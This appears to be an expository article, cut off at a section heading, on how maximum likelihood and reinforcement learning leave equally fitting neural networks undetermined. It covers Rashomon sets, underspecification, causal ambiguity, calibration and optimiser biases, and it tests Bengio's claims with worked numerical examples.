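# Ambiguity among equally fitting neural networks under maximum likelihood and reinforcement learning

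## What it means for two networks to fit the data equally well

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of an X-ray or the words of a question, and produces an answer. In the simplest design, the input passes through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers z from the previous layer and computes σ(Wz + b), where W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets and σ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

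To train a network, developers collect inputs with their correct answers and choose a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs get further from those answers. An optimiser, usually some form of stochastic gradient descent, then adjusts the weights in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss on a few examples. This usually amounts to maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the observed data as probable as possible. For classifiers and language models, this is the same as minimising cross-entropy loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct answer.

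Developers test the trained network on held-out examples, which they set aside at random before training. A good score is evidence that the network will do well on new inputs of the same kind. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of input, such as those from a new hospital or a new kind of user. This difference between the inputs in training and in use is called distribution shift.

Reinforcement learning trains a network without giving it correct answers. The network acts, the environment or a human judge returns a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The function an agent uses to choose its actions is its policy, which includes a language model's way of choosing its answers. Maximum likelihood and reinforcement learning can both train a network end to end, meaning that one network goes from raw input to final output or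 action and is trained to improve a single score, with no separately learned set of explanations in between.

Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Many runs also use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step. A single number, the seed, fixes all these choices. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) counts the seed among a developer's arbitrary choices, whose effect on the finished model nobody can foresee. It distinguishes these from intentional choices, such as adding altered images to make a classifier more robust, and from conventional ones, such as using a popular architecture because everyone else does. Two runs that differ only in the seed end with different weights but usually have nearly the same test score. Whether the difference in weights matters depends on whether the two networks compute different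 functions.

### Duplicates

Different weights can compute exactly the same function. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with every weight that leads into or out of them, does not change the network's outputs. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, write this out for any reordering of a layer's units, represented by a permutation matrix P. The layer's weights W become PW, its biases b become Pb, and the next layer's weights V become VPᵀ. Since the activation function σ acts on each entry separately, σ(PWz + Pb) equals Pσ(Wz + b) for any layer input z, and Pᵀ then restores the original order.

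Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10^3,498 such reorderings for a small network with three layers of 512 units and 10^55,109 for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. By comparison, an upper estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10^82. ReLU networks have further duplicates, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's output unchanged. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that reordering works for any choice of σ, but this rescaling fails for smoother choices such as the sigmoid.

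These copies give the same output for every input, so it doesn't matter which one the optimiser reaches. We therefore use "solution" to mean the function, and count all the sets of weights that compute it as one solution.

The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) distinguishes weight transformations that preserve a network's outputs on all data from those that preserve them only on a subset or for a particular distribution. The second kind is a problem because, when the subset is the training data, the transformation changes the function the network computes without changing the loss.

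### Two features that always agree

The smallest case needs two weights and no hidden layers. Let the prediction be w1·x1 + w2·x2, where x1 and x2 are two features of the input. In all the training data, x1 = x2 and the target is y = x1. For example, x1 could be the shape of the object in a photograph and x2 its background. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) describes a collection of photographs where birds appear in nature and cars appear in cities, so either feature is enough to get the label right.

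On the training data, the prediction reduces to (w1 + w2)·x1, so every pair of weights with w1 + w2 = 1 fits exactly. The prediction is w1 − w2 on a new input, (1, −1), where the two features differ, as they do in the example of the bird in the street.

| Weights (w1, w2) | Prediction at (2, 2), as in training | Prediction at (1, −1), new |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| (½, ½) | 2 | 0 |
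| (3, −2) | 2 | 5 |

The last column can hold any number c, because the weights w1 = (1 + c)/2 and w2 = (1 − c)/2 fit the training data perfectly and predict c at the new input. Adding t to w1 and subtracting it from w2 changes the output by t·(x1 − x2), which is zero on every training example and 2t at (1, −1).

More data of the same kind would not determine the two weights, because every training example with a nonzero x1 gives the same equation, w1 + w2 = 1. A single example with x1 ≠ x2 would give a second equation and determine both weights. The set-up gives the rule as y = x1, but the training data support y = x2 just as well. Only someone who knows that the labels are meant to identify birds, not scenery, can say which rule is right.

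Researchers distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself, so the same input can lead to different results however much we study it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which explanation is right. The two-feature example contains no noise, so any doubt about (1, −1) is entirely epistemic. Ganesh and colleagues describe this kind of uncertainty as reducible with better data and better algorithms. That is true here too, but the data must include examples in which the two features don't vary together.

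### Near-optimal sets, and why the held-out test cannot choose

Real networks seldom tie exactly, so a definition needs some slack. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, start from a reference model f_ref, which could be as humble as the flowchart an emergency room already uses to predict how severe an injury is. For a class of models F, a loss L and a tolerance ε, their Rashomon set is

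R(ε) = { f in F : E[L(f, Z)] ≤ E[L(f_ref, Z)] + ε },

where Z is a random example, input and answer together, and E takes the average over the whole population such examples come from. In words, it holds every model whose expected loss is at most ε worse than the reference.

Nobody can observe the population, so everyone works with an empirical version, and the versions differ. Fisher and colleagues use the loss on the sample at hand. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses the error on a test set and leaves ε to the application. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, measure from the best model in the class instead of a chosen reference. The choice between training and test data matters for large networks, because a set defined by training loss alone will also contain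 networks that memorised the training examples and do badly on everything else. Nobody would deploy those networks, so the interesting ties are among models that also do well on test data.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors from F*, the set of near-optimal predictors with equivalent expected loss on the training distribution. Counting only the predictors that a procedure could return is narrower than Fisher's definition, since a Rashomon set also includes functions that no optimiser would ever reach.

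A held-out test cannot pick the best member of F*. The test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, so the average loss on them estimates the quantity on which the members of F* tie. A larger test set only makes that estimate more precise. In the two-feature example, every test input has x1 = x2, so all the solutions have zero test loss.

A little variety in the data may not fix the test either. Suppose that one input in a thousand is (1, −1), with correct answer 1. Among the pairs with w1 + w2 = 1, the error at that input is 2·w2, so the average squared error over all inputs is 0.001 × 4·w2². Perfect minimisation would now find (1, 0). But because the input is so rare, a tolerance of ε = 0.001 relative to (1, 0) still keeps every such pair with w2 between −½ and ½ in the set, and their predictions at (1, −1) range from 0 to 2.

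Teney and colleagues conclude that test scores from the training distribution cannot be used to select a model for other distributions without a further assumption. They also try to measure the problem as the share of a model class made up of models that fit the data but contradict one another on nearly every shifted input. Read literally, that condition is too strong, because two of any three yes-or-no classifiers must agree on a given input, so no three models could satisfy it. The underlying idea doesn't depend on the formula, though. Their paper also helps distinguish two terms. Predictive multiplicity is disagreement on individual cases from the familiar distribution among models with about the same accuracy there. Underspecification, as they use it, concerns what happens outside that distribution. Apicella and colleagues add a case that neither term quite covers, in which two models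 give the same answer on different grounds. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same answers throughout training while relying on different features, and this becomes visible only when the features differ.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from an older explanation for why networks fail after distribution shift, a structural conflict between the training data and the intended task. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. The ink could carry information that the rest of the image lacked, so the most accurate predictor on the training distribution had to use it. In such a case, two identically trained networks should fail in the same way. With underspecification, F* may contain a good solution while the training procedure returns a different one, and the failures vary from seed to seed. Detecting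 underspecification takes a stress test, an evaluation on inputs designed to separate the candidates, such as the single input (1, −1).

### From Rashomon to Bengio's charge

The name "Rashomon" comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses agree on the facts of a crime but tell very different stories about it. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed it in *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001), where he worried that colleagues were fitting one simple model to their data and then concluding from it which variables mattered. With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a regression, and many of the resulting equations will usually come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman printed three such equations as an illustration, and no variable appears in all three.

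Breiman also mentioned that he had trained a small neural network 100 times from random initial weights on simple three-dimensional data and found 32 distinct minima with about equal test error. He did not explain in that passage how he distinguished a new minimum from a reshuffled copy of an old one, though he wrote that each gave a different picture. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) points out that Breiman's opponents therefore could not determine which model had generated their data.

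D'Amour (2021) reports in *Revisiting Rashomon* that the problem grew as predictions improved, because the gains came from ever larger and more flexible model classes, which offer more ways to predict well. By then he and 39 colleagues had named the problem "underspecification" and found it in image, language and medical systems. Only after finishing did he notice that Breiman had already run a small version of their experiment. In the journal version, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) made explicit that the term applies to the full procedure for training and validating a predictor, so a different way of validating can change whether the procedure counts as underspecified.

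In the 2024 essay *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, argues that maximum likelihood and reinforcement learning are likely to pick one explanatory hypothesis implicitly and ignore most of the other plausible ones, "because nothing in their training objective demands otherwise". He writes that the chosen hypothesis is probably neither the correct one nor a mixture that contains it, since any plausible hypothesis or mixture would maximise the likelihood or the reward. The resulting network is sometimes confidently wrong, possibly about something very important. He adds that even infinite observational data may not be enough to settle causal questions. If two quantities rise and fall together, either may cause the other, and the two explanations can fit every observation but imply different results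 when somebody intervenes.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) restates the criticism in terms of incentives. Under the usual training objectives, a learner scores just as well if it puts all its belief in a single explanation, and reward maximisation can converge on any one of the policies that locally maximise the reward. The paper gives the example of two equally good explanations, only one of which predicts that an action is harmful. If that one puts the probability of harm at 100% and the other puts it at 0%, the sensible estimate is 50%, but a system that has committed to one of them will report 0% or 100%. As a remedy, Bengio proposes a system that considers many explanations and rejects actions that a plausible one predicts to be harmful. The criticism could be right even if this remedy fails.

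The charge contains claims of different strength. The claim that the objective does not distinguish among solutions that fit equally well is true almost by definition, and the two-feature example proves it for one case. But the objective neither requires nor penalises hedging, so whether training commits to one explanation depends on the optimiser and the data. The claim that the chosen explanation is probably wrong depends on them too. Bengio supports it by noting that there could be exponentially many candidates, but their number alone proves little, since ResNet50 has 10^55,109 ways of representing a single function. The argument requires many different functions, and a choice among them that is more or less unrelated to which is correct. Optimisers generally have an inductive bias, a tendency to return some solutions rather than others that fit as well. If that bias happened to favour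 correct explanations, the objective's failure to distinguish among equally good fits would do much less damage than Bengio fears.

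## What maximum likelihood leaves undecided

To see what maximum likelihood measures, write p_f(y | x) for the probability that solution f gives to answer y when the input is x. For training examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), the log-likelihood of f is

log p_f(y₁ | x₁) + log p_f(y₂ | x₂) + … + log p_f(yₙ | xₙ).

Cross-entropy loss is this sum with the sign reversed, usually divided by n. The sum depends on the function only through its values at the n training inputs, so two functions that give the same probabilities at those inputs have the same log-likelihood, however much they differ elsewhere.

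A mixture of two solutions that agree at the training inputs has the same likelihood as either one. If the mixture gives weight λ to solution f and 1 − λ to solution g, its probability for y is λ·p_f(y | x) + (1 − λ)·p_g(y | x), which equals both p_f and p_g wherever they agree. In the two-feature example, adding a little Gaussian noise of fixed spread to each prediction gives it a likelihood. At the new input (1, −1), an even mixture of the rules (1, 0) and (0, 1) then puts half its probability near 1 and half near −1. The single rule with weights (½, ½) predicts about 0, with as narrow a spread as either of the other rules. All four predictors have the same likelihood, but only the mixture reflects uncertainty about which rule is right.

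The tie depends on the solutions agreeing on the training inputs. Suppose there are two training examples, and f gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while g gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Each has a likelihood of 0.09. An even mixture gives each correct answer a probability of 0.5, so its likelihood is 0.25. Maximum likelihood therefore favours mixing solutions when they disagree about the training data.

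### What more data can settle

Some ambiguity comes from having too few examples. If one photograph in a thousand shows a bird in the street or a car in the woods, a training set of 100 photographs has about a 90% chance of containing no such photograph. A set of 100,000 will contain about 100, and the shape rule and the background rule will then have different likelihoods.

If a source never includes such scenes, as in the two-feature example, more photographs from it won't break the tie. Teney and colleagues list kinds of data that could help, including data from several environments and counterfactual examples, which change one feature and keep the rest the same. Without such data, someone has to supply an assumption, for instance by designing the network around what they know about the task.

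Even unlimited data covering every combination of values can leave causal questions open. Let X and Y each be 0 or 1, with P(X=1) = 0.5 and Y equal to X 90% of the time. Two models can produce this distribution. In one, X causes Y, so the model draws X first and then draws Y given X. The other has Y causing X and draws them in the opposite order.

| X, Y | "X causes Y": P(X) × P(Y given X) | "Y causes X": P(Y) × P(X given Y) |
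|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| 1, 1 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |

The two models give every possible data set the same likelihood, but they make different predictions when someone intervenes. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner, 2025) defines an intervention as replacing one variable's factor in the product and keeping the others. Forcing Y to be 1 therefore replaces the factor for Y. The "X causes Y" model keeps P(X), so P(X=1) stays at 0.5, while the "Y causes X" model keeps P(X given Y), so P(X=1) becomes 0.9. An even mixture of the two models fits the data just as well and predicts 0.7. A third model, in which a hidden variable causes both X and Y, could also fit, and it would leave P(X=1) at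 0.5.

*A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point with rain and umbrellas. If X is rain and Y is an open umbrella, seeing an open umbrella makes rain more likely under both models. Opening an umbrella doesn't make it rain, but a record of wet days and open umbrellas doesn't contain that fact.

The mistake is easier to make when the variables are less familiar. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe a survey in which people with worse headaches take more aspirin. Even if aspirin does nothing, headaches last longer on average among people who took a higher dose. A network that learns to predict duration from dose would be accurate for people who choose their own dose, but not for people whose doctor assigns one. They recommend writing down a joint model of the observed world and the world after the intervention,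 with explicit assumptions about what the two share, and they do not see the error as a fault in probability theory. The likelihood of the survey data cannot supply those assumptions.

With more than two variables, observational data can rule out some causal graphs, diagrams with an arrow from each variable to those it directly causes. Suppose X causes Z and Z causes Y. X and Y then vary together, but not among cases with the same Z. The same pattern appears if both arrows point the other way, or if Z causes both X and Y. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) uses these three graphs to illustrate a Markov equivalence class, the set of all graphs that imply the same conditional independencies. A graph in which X and Y both cause Z belongs to a different class, because X and Y are then independent overall and associated only among cases with the same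 Z.

Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same "v-structures". A v-structure is a place where two variables with no direct link both point to a third. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) restates this theorem.

Bengio describes the Markov equivalence class as the set of causal graphs compatible with a distribution, but that set can also include graphs outside the class. If all the variables are independent of one another, the data don't rule out any causal structure, because every structure can produce such variables, as *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (2025) points out.

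A change in the world can distinguish two causal models that fit equally well. Suppose X causes Y, and P(X=1) rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the mechanism that links them stays the same. The "X causes Y" model has to change only that number, while the reversed model has to change all three of its numbers: P(Y=1) goes from 0.5 to 0.74, P(X=1 given Y=1) from 0.9 to about 0.97, and P(X=1 given Y=0) from 0.1 to about 0.31. Bengio and colleagues tested this in 2019 with variables that take ten values each, where the correct model has 9 numbers to relearn and the reversed one has 99. Across 10,000 simulated runs, the correct model typically adapted faster, and the gap was widest within the first 10 to 20 examples after the change. Both models reached the same likelihood again with enough new data, so the evidence about causal direction was in how fast they adapted, which ordinary maximum likelihood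 ignores.

### Why confidence grows as well

A classifier might compute a score s for each photograph and turn it into a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that the photograph shows a bird. If the score is positive for every bird in training and negative for every car, the classifier separates the data. Doubling all its weights then raises the probability of every correct answer, and doubling them again raises it further, so no finite weights maximize the likelihood.

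Suppose the training birds are at (1, 1) and the cars at (−1, −1), where the first coordinate is shape and the second is background. A bird in the street is at (1, −1). Three classifiers fit the training data equally well at every scale c. One uses only shape, with weights (c, 0), one uses only background, with weights (0, c), and one uses both equally, with weights (c/2, c/2).

| Scale c | Probability of the correct answer in training | P(bird) in the street, shape only | P(bird) in the street, background only | P(bird) in the street, both equally |
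|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.5 |

Each row has a higher likelihood than the one above it. The shape and background classifiers come to give opposite answers, with near certainty, for a photograph unlike any in the training data. Equal weights keep the prediction uncertain, but this does not increase the likelihood, so whether training finds them depends on the optimiser.

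Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on linearly separable data sends a linear classifier's weights to infinity. The weights grow slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only about doubles them. Real training stops long before that limit, so the finished classifier's confidence depends partly on when training stopped. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts this with regression, where finite weights can fit the data exactly, as on the line w1 + w2 = 1. Separable classification has no such finite solution, only directions in which the weights can keep growing.

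The argument fails if the same input appears with different answers. In a large collection of text, the same opening words have many continuations, and a model that put nearly all its probability on one of them would have a high loss whenever another appeared.

A separate problem is that ReLU networks can become overconfident on inputs far from the training data. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear formula, plus a constant, within each. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that if you keep moving outward in a fixed direction, you eventually stay in one region. The class scores there change linearly with distance, generally at different rates, so one class's lead over the others keeps growing and its probability approaches 1. This requires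 only a mild condition on the weights, which need not be large. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, only moves the same confidence further out.

Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't directly cover images, because pixel values are bounded. They also show that it doesn't apply to radial basis function networks, whose units respond mainly to inputs near particular training examples. With the same cross-entropy loss, these networks give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data, so the architecture matters as well as the loss. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to a single network and proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the data. Maximum likelihood therefore doesn't make overconfidence far from the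 data inevitable. However, a safeguard based on distance could easily miss the bird in the street, which combines two familiar features in an unfamiliar way but is not especially far from the training data.

### What a proper scoring rule guarantees

A good argument for log-loss (also called cross-entropy loss) is that it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. Suppose 70% of the photographs that look a certain way show birds. Predicting 0.7 for them gives an average loss of 0.61, in natural logarithms, compared with 0.69 for predicting 0.5 and 1.39 for predicting 0.99. Log-loss therefore penalises unjustified confidence far more than uncertainty, provided that the data include cases where the confident prediction is wrong.

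Despite this, training does not always produce a calibrated network. A network is calibrated if, for example, about 40% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 40% turn out to be positive. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the inputs of one class are spread evenly from −3 to 1 and those of the other from −1 to 3. A logistic regression can predict 0.5 for every input and be perfectly calibrated, but minimising log-loss produces a curve with lower loss and poor calibration.

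Błasiok and colleagues' main theorem is that a predictor is close to calibrated exactly when no simple adjustment of its output probabilities would lower its expected loss by much. A deep network could usually learn such an adjustment with a few extra layers, so a well-trained one should gain little from it. They use this to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated. Those networks fitted small data sets perfectly, so their low training loss was a poor guide to their loss on fresh examples. When the data set is massive, the two losses are nearly the same. On this account, excessive confidence on familiar inputs is largely caused by too little data.

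All these guarantees concern averages over one distribution. If training photographs always show birds in nature and cars in cities, the shape classifier and the background classifier are both almost perfectly calibrated at c = 10, because each is almost certain and always right. The bird in the street doesn't affect the average because no training photograph shows one. The two causal models are also calibrated, since rain accompanies 90% of the open umbrellas that people observe. Those observations don't test either model's prediction about an umbrella that an experimenter opens.

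### Testing Bengio's two claims

Bengio's first claim, that the training objective doesn't require alternatives, is correct for explanations that agree on the training data. When explanations disagree on that data, log-loss favours spreading probability across them. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) proves that the best predictor for a family of tasks with different hidden rules averages over the rules that fit the examples so far. But a large data set eliminates most explanations that conflict with it. Those that remain tend to agree on the data and differ elsewhere, where committing to one explanation and hedging between several give the same training loss.

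His second claim, that the explanation training picks is probably wrong, also assumes that the optimiser's inductive bias doesn't lead it to the right one. Suppose 1,000 functions fit the data equally well and one of them is right. If training returned each equally often, it would return the right one 0.1% of the time. If the inductive bias led training to the right one in 95% of runs, his claim would be false even though the other 999 fit just as well. The likelihoods are the same in both cases.

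In their 2025 paper on catastrophic risks, Bengio and colleagues favour the simpler of two theories with equal likelihood. They halve a theory's prior weight for each extra bit needed to describe it, so a theory that is 10 bits shorter than its rival gets 1,024 times the weight. An optimiser with a similar preference for simple functions might usually return the most probable candidate.

Bengio also says that the choice probably isn't a mixture that contains the correct explanation. But if every mixture of the plausible explanations maximises the likelihood, nearly all of those mixtures contain the correct one, since leaving it out requires a weight of exactly zero. With exponentially many explanations, though, its weight would typically be negligible. Bengio needs to show that the correct explanation gets too little weight to affect the answers that matter. It isn't enough to show that the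 mixture is wrong in some respect. In the two-feature example, the weights (0.9, 0.1) don't match the intended rule, but they predict 0.8 at (1, −1), where the right answer is 1.

Training may not choose indiscriminately among functions that fit equally well. Soudry and colleagues observe that most functions that minimise a large network's training loss would do badly on new examples, yet the optimiser tends to find one that does well. This evidence concerns new examples of the same kind as the training data, and the shape and background rules both do well on those. In the binary causal example, even preferring the simpler model does not help, because both models have three parameters with the same values. If neither causal direction is more plausible beforehand, the choice between them is arbitrary.

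The system that Bengio now proposes instead needs the same sort of premise. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want a training objective that measures the distance from a single target, the predictions of a Bayesian reasoner. Training with finite resources would still stop short of that target, at one of many predictors with a similar loss. To argue that it is unlikely to stop at a dangerous one, they assume that dangerous predictors are very rare among those that random initialisation would produce, and that training does not systematically steer toward them. Rarity is reassuring here, but it is a concern in the 2024 essay because there the correct explanation is the rare one.

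## How training settles on one solution

Bengio's claim that training probably picks the wrong explanation depends on how an optimiser chooses among solutions that fit equally well. We can work this out exactly for the two-feature example. Every training example has the form (x, x) with target x, so the prediction is off by (w1 + w2 − 1)·x. The squared error then has the same slope with respect to each weight, 2(w1 + w2 − 1)·x². Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to that slope, so it always moves both weights by the same amount.

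Suppose the weights start at (0.3, −0.2), the example is (1, 1) and the step size is 0.1. The prediction is 0.1 and the error is −0.9, so both weights rise by 0.18, to 0.48 and −0.02. The difference between them is still 0.5.

Training from initial weights (a, b) therefore ends where w1 + w2 = 1 and w1 − w2 = a − b, so the prediction at (1, −1) is a − b.

| Initial weights | Final weights | Prediction at (1, −1) |
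|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| (0.3, −0.2) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.5 |
| (−0.4, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) | −0.6 |
| (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |

The answer depends only on the initial weights, not on the number or order of the examples or on when training stops. The right answer is 1, so a run gets it only if its initial weights happen to differ by exactly 1. Developers usually draw initial weights at random around zero, so a negative answer is as likely as a positive one.

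Weight decay, a common addition to training, removes this dependence. It shrinks every weight by the same small fraction at each step, so the difference between the weights shrinks too. At 0.01% per step, the difference falls to 37% of its initial value after 10,000 steps and to less than 1% after 50,000. All runs then end with nearly equal weights and wrongly predict about 0.

### Small weights and wide margins

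From (0, 0), gradient descent reaches (½, ½), the fitting solution with the smallest norm. The norm of a pair of weights is √(w1² + w2²), about 0.71 for (½, ½), 1 for (1, 0) and 3.6 for (3, −2). Gradient descent from zero also reaches the smallest-norm fit in any other linear regression with more weights than the data can determine. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so weights that start at zero never gain a component at right angles to all those inputs. Such a component would increase the norm without changing any training prediction. The lecture notes *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) point out that nobody designed the algorithm to favor small weights. From any other starting point, gradient descent ends at the fitting solution nearest to that point.

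A small norm is useful if the true rule needs only small weights. The lecture notes explain that random labels can be fitted only with large weights, so a learner that minimises the norm adapts to how much structure the data contain. But the norm depends on arbitrary choices, such as the units of each feature. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) warns that the norm can fail to explain performance on new examples even in linear models.

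In classification, when a linear rule separates the classes, the norm of the weights grows without limit, but their direction can still settle. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction from any starting point. This is the direction whose boundary leaves the widest gap to the nearest training example. If birds are at (1, 1) and cars at (−1, −1), the maximum-margin direction gives both features equal weight.

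The starting point still matters for the bird in the street, at (1, −1), because it lies exactly on the limiting boundary. Both weights change by the same amount, so its score stays at its starting value, a − b, throughout training. A run with a − b = 0.5 gives it a 62% probability of being a bird, and a run with a − b = −0.6 gives it 35%.

If the background is the stronger signal, with birds at (1, 2) and cars at (−1, −2), the maximum-margin weights are proportional to (1, 2). A bird in the street at (1, −2) then gets a score proportional to 1 − 4 = −3. With enough training, every run classifies it as a car with growing confidence, whatever its initial weights. When the two features are equally strong, the classification depends on the seed instead.

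The solution also depends on the optimiser. Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's slope. If it starts from zero in the unbalanced example, it moves both weights by almost the same amount and ends in the direction (1, 1). Suppose a new photograph shows a very bird-like shape against a city background, at (3, −2). The weights from gradient descent give it a score of 3 − 4 = −1 and classify it as a car, while those from Adam give it 3 − 2 = 1 and classify it as a bird. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar difference in a simulation where they multiplied one coordinate by 20. Gradient descent approached the maximum-margin direction, but Adam had not after two million passes through the data. Adding momentum or taking the examples in random batches made no qualitative difference.

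These results apply only partly to deep networks. The proof covers a multilayer ReLU network if training adjusts a single layer, the loss goes to zero and the units eventually stop switching on and off. In nonlinear networks, many different solutions can share the widest margin and the smallest norm, and Soudry and colleagues expect further biases to select among them. They also trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories. Between passes 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The solution was still changing long after the training loss was close to zero, and stopping at the lowest validation loss would have produced a less accurate network.

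### Simple functions

Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much an ordinary network can memorise. They trained a 1.6-million-weight version of the Inception image classifier on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones. It fitted both sets perfectly, but scored 86% on test images after training on the true labels and 10%, no better than guessing, after training on the random ones. Both runs used the same architecture and optimiser, and neither used weight decay or altered training images. Adding both when training on the true labels raised test accuracy only to 89%. These explicit restraints helped, but they could not be the main reason the network did well on new images.

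A popular explanation is that networks favour simple functions. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) drew random weights ten billion times for a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 2^128 such functions, so if each were equally likely, the draws would almost never produce the same one twice. Some functions came up many times, and these were mostly simple by the paper's measure, which is based on how far the function's table of outputs can be compressed. The weights were untrained, so this bias comes from the architecture and how the weights were drawn.

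A preference of this kind can explain why a network with millions of weights doesn't simply memorise. Suppose someone fixes a prior probability P(f) for every function before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every function f satisfies

error of f on new examples ≤ error of f in training + √[(ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

If P halves with each extra bit needed to describe a function, a 1,000-bit function that fits 50,000 examples perfectly has an error of at most 8.3% on new examples, with 95% confidence. For a 10,000-bit function, the limit is 26%. These limits don't depend on how many functions the network can represent.

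Andrew Gordon Wilson builds on bounds of this type in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). He argues that a learner can generalise without restricting the set of functions it can represent, as long as it has a soft preference for simpler functions that fit the data. One of his examples is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows with each term's power. It can bend as much as needed to fit the data, but otherwise stays close to a low-degree curve. He also argues that overparameterisation and harmless memorisation of noise are not unique to neural networks, and that older theory can already explain them.

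However, the guarantee covers only new examples from the same source. If the shape rule and the background rule are equally short, they get the same bound, and if the background rule is shorter, it gets a better one. Shah and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the danger in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They joined each picture of a car or truck to a handwritten 0 or 1, so that either half of the image was enough to predict the label. The networks they trained relied on the digit alone. Shuffling the digits among the test images reduced accuracy to about chance, while shuffling the vehicles hardly affected it.

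"Simple" is also harder to define than these experiments suggest. Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021), in *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, added a fourth channel to the red, green and blue channels of CIFAR-10 photographs. They split the ten categories into two groups of five and built the extra channel so that a linear rule could separate the groups using that channel alone. A plain multilayer network always used this channel. Two convolutional networks, LeNet and ResNet-18, used it only when its signal lay along a direction to which an untrained network of that type is sensitive. Otherwise, they relied on the photographs, although this required a far more complicated rule and gave worse test accuracy.

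Rotating the signal to another direction doesn't make the linear rule longer to write down, so a measure of simplicity that ignores the architecture cannot explain the switch. The simplicity account could instead call a function simple if the given network learns it easily, but it would then predict nothing until someone measured what each architecture learns easily. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues adjusted the noise to make the switch clear, so their experiment doesn't show how often it happens with natural data. Their result still makes it risky to assume that a convolutional network has learned the most obvious pattern.

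### The volume account

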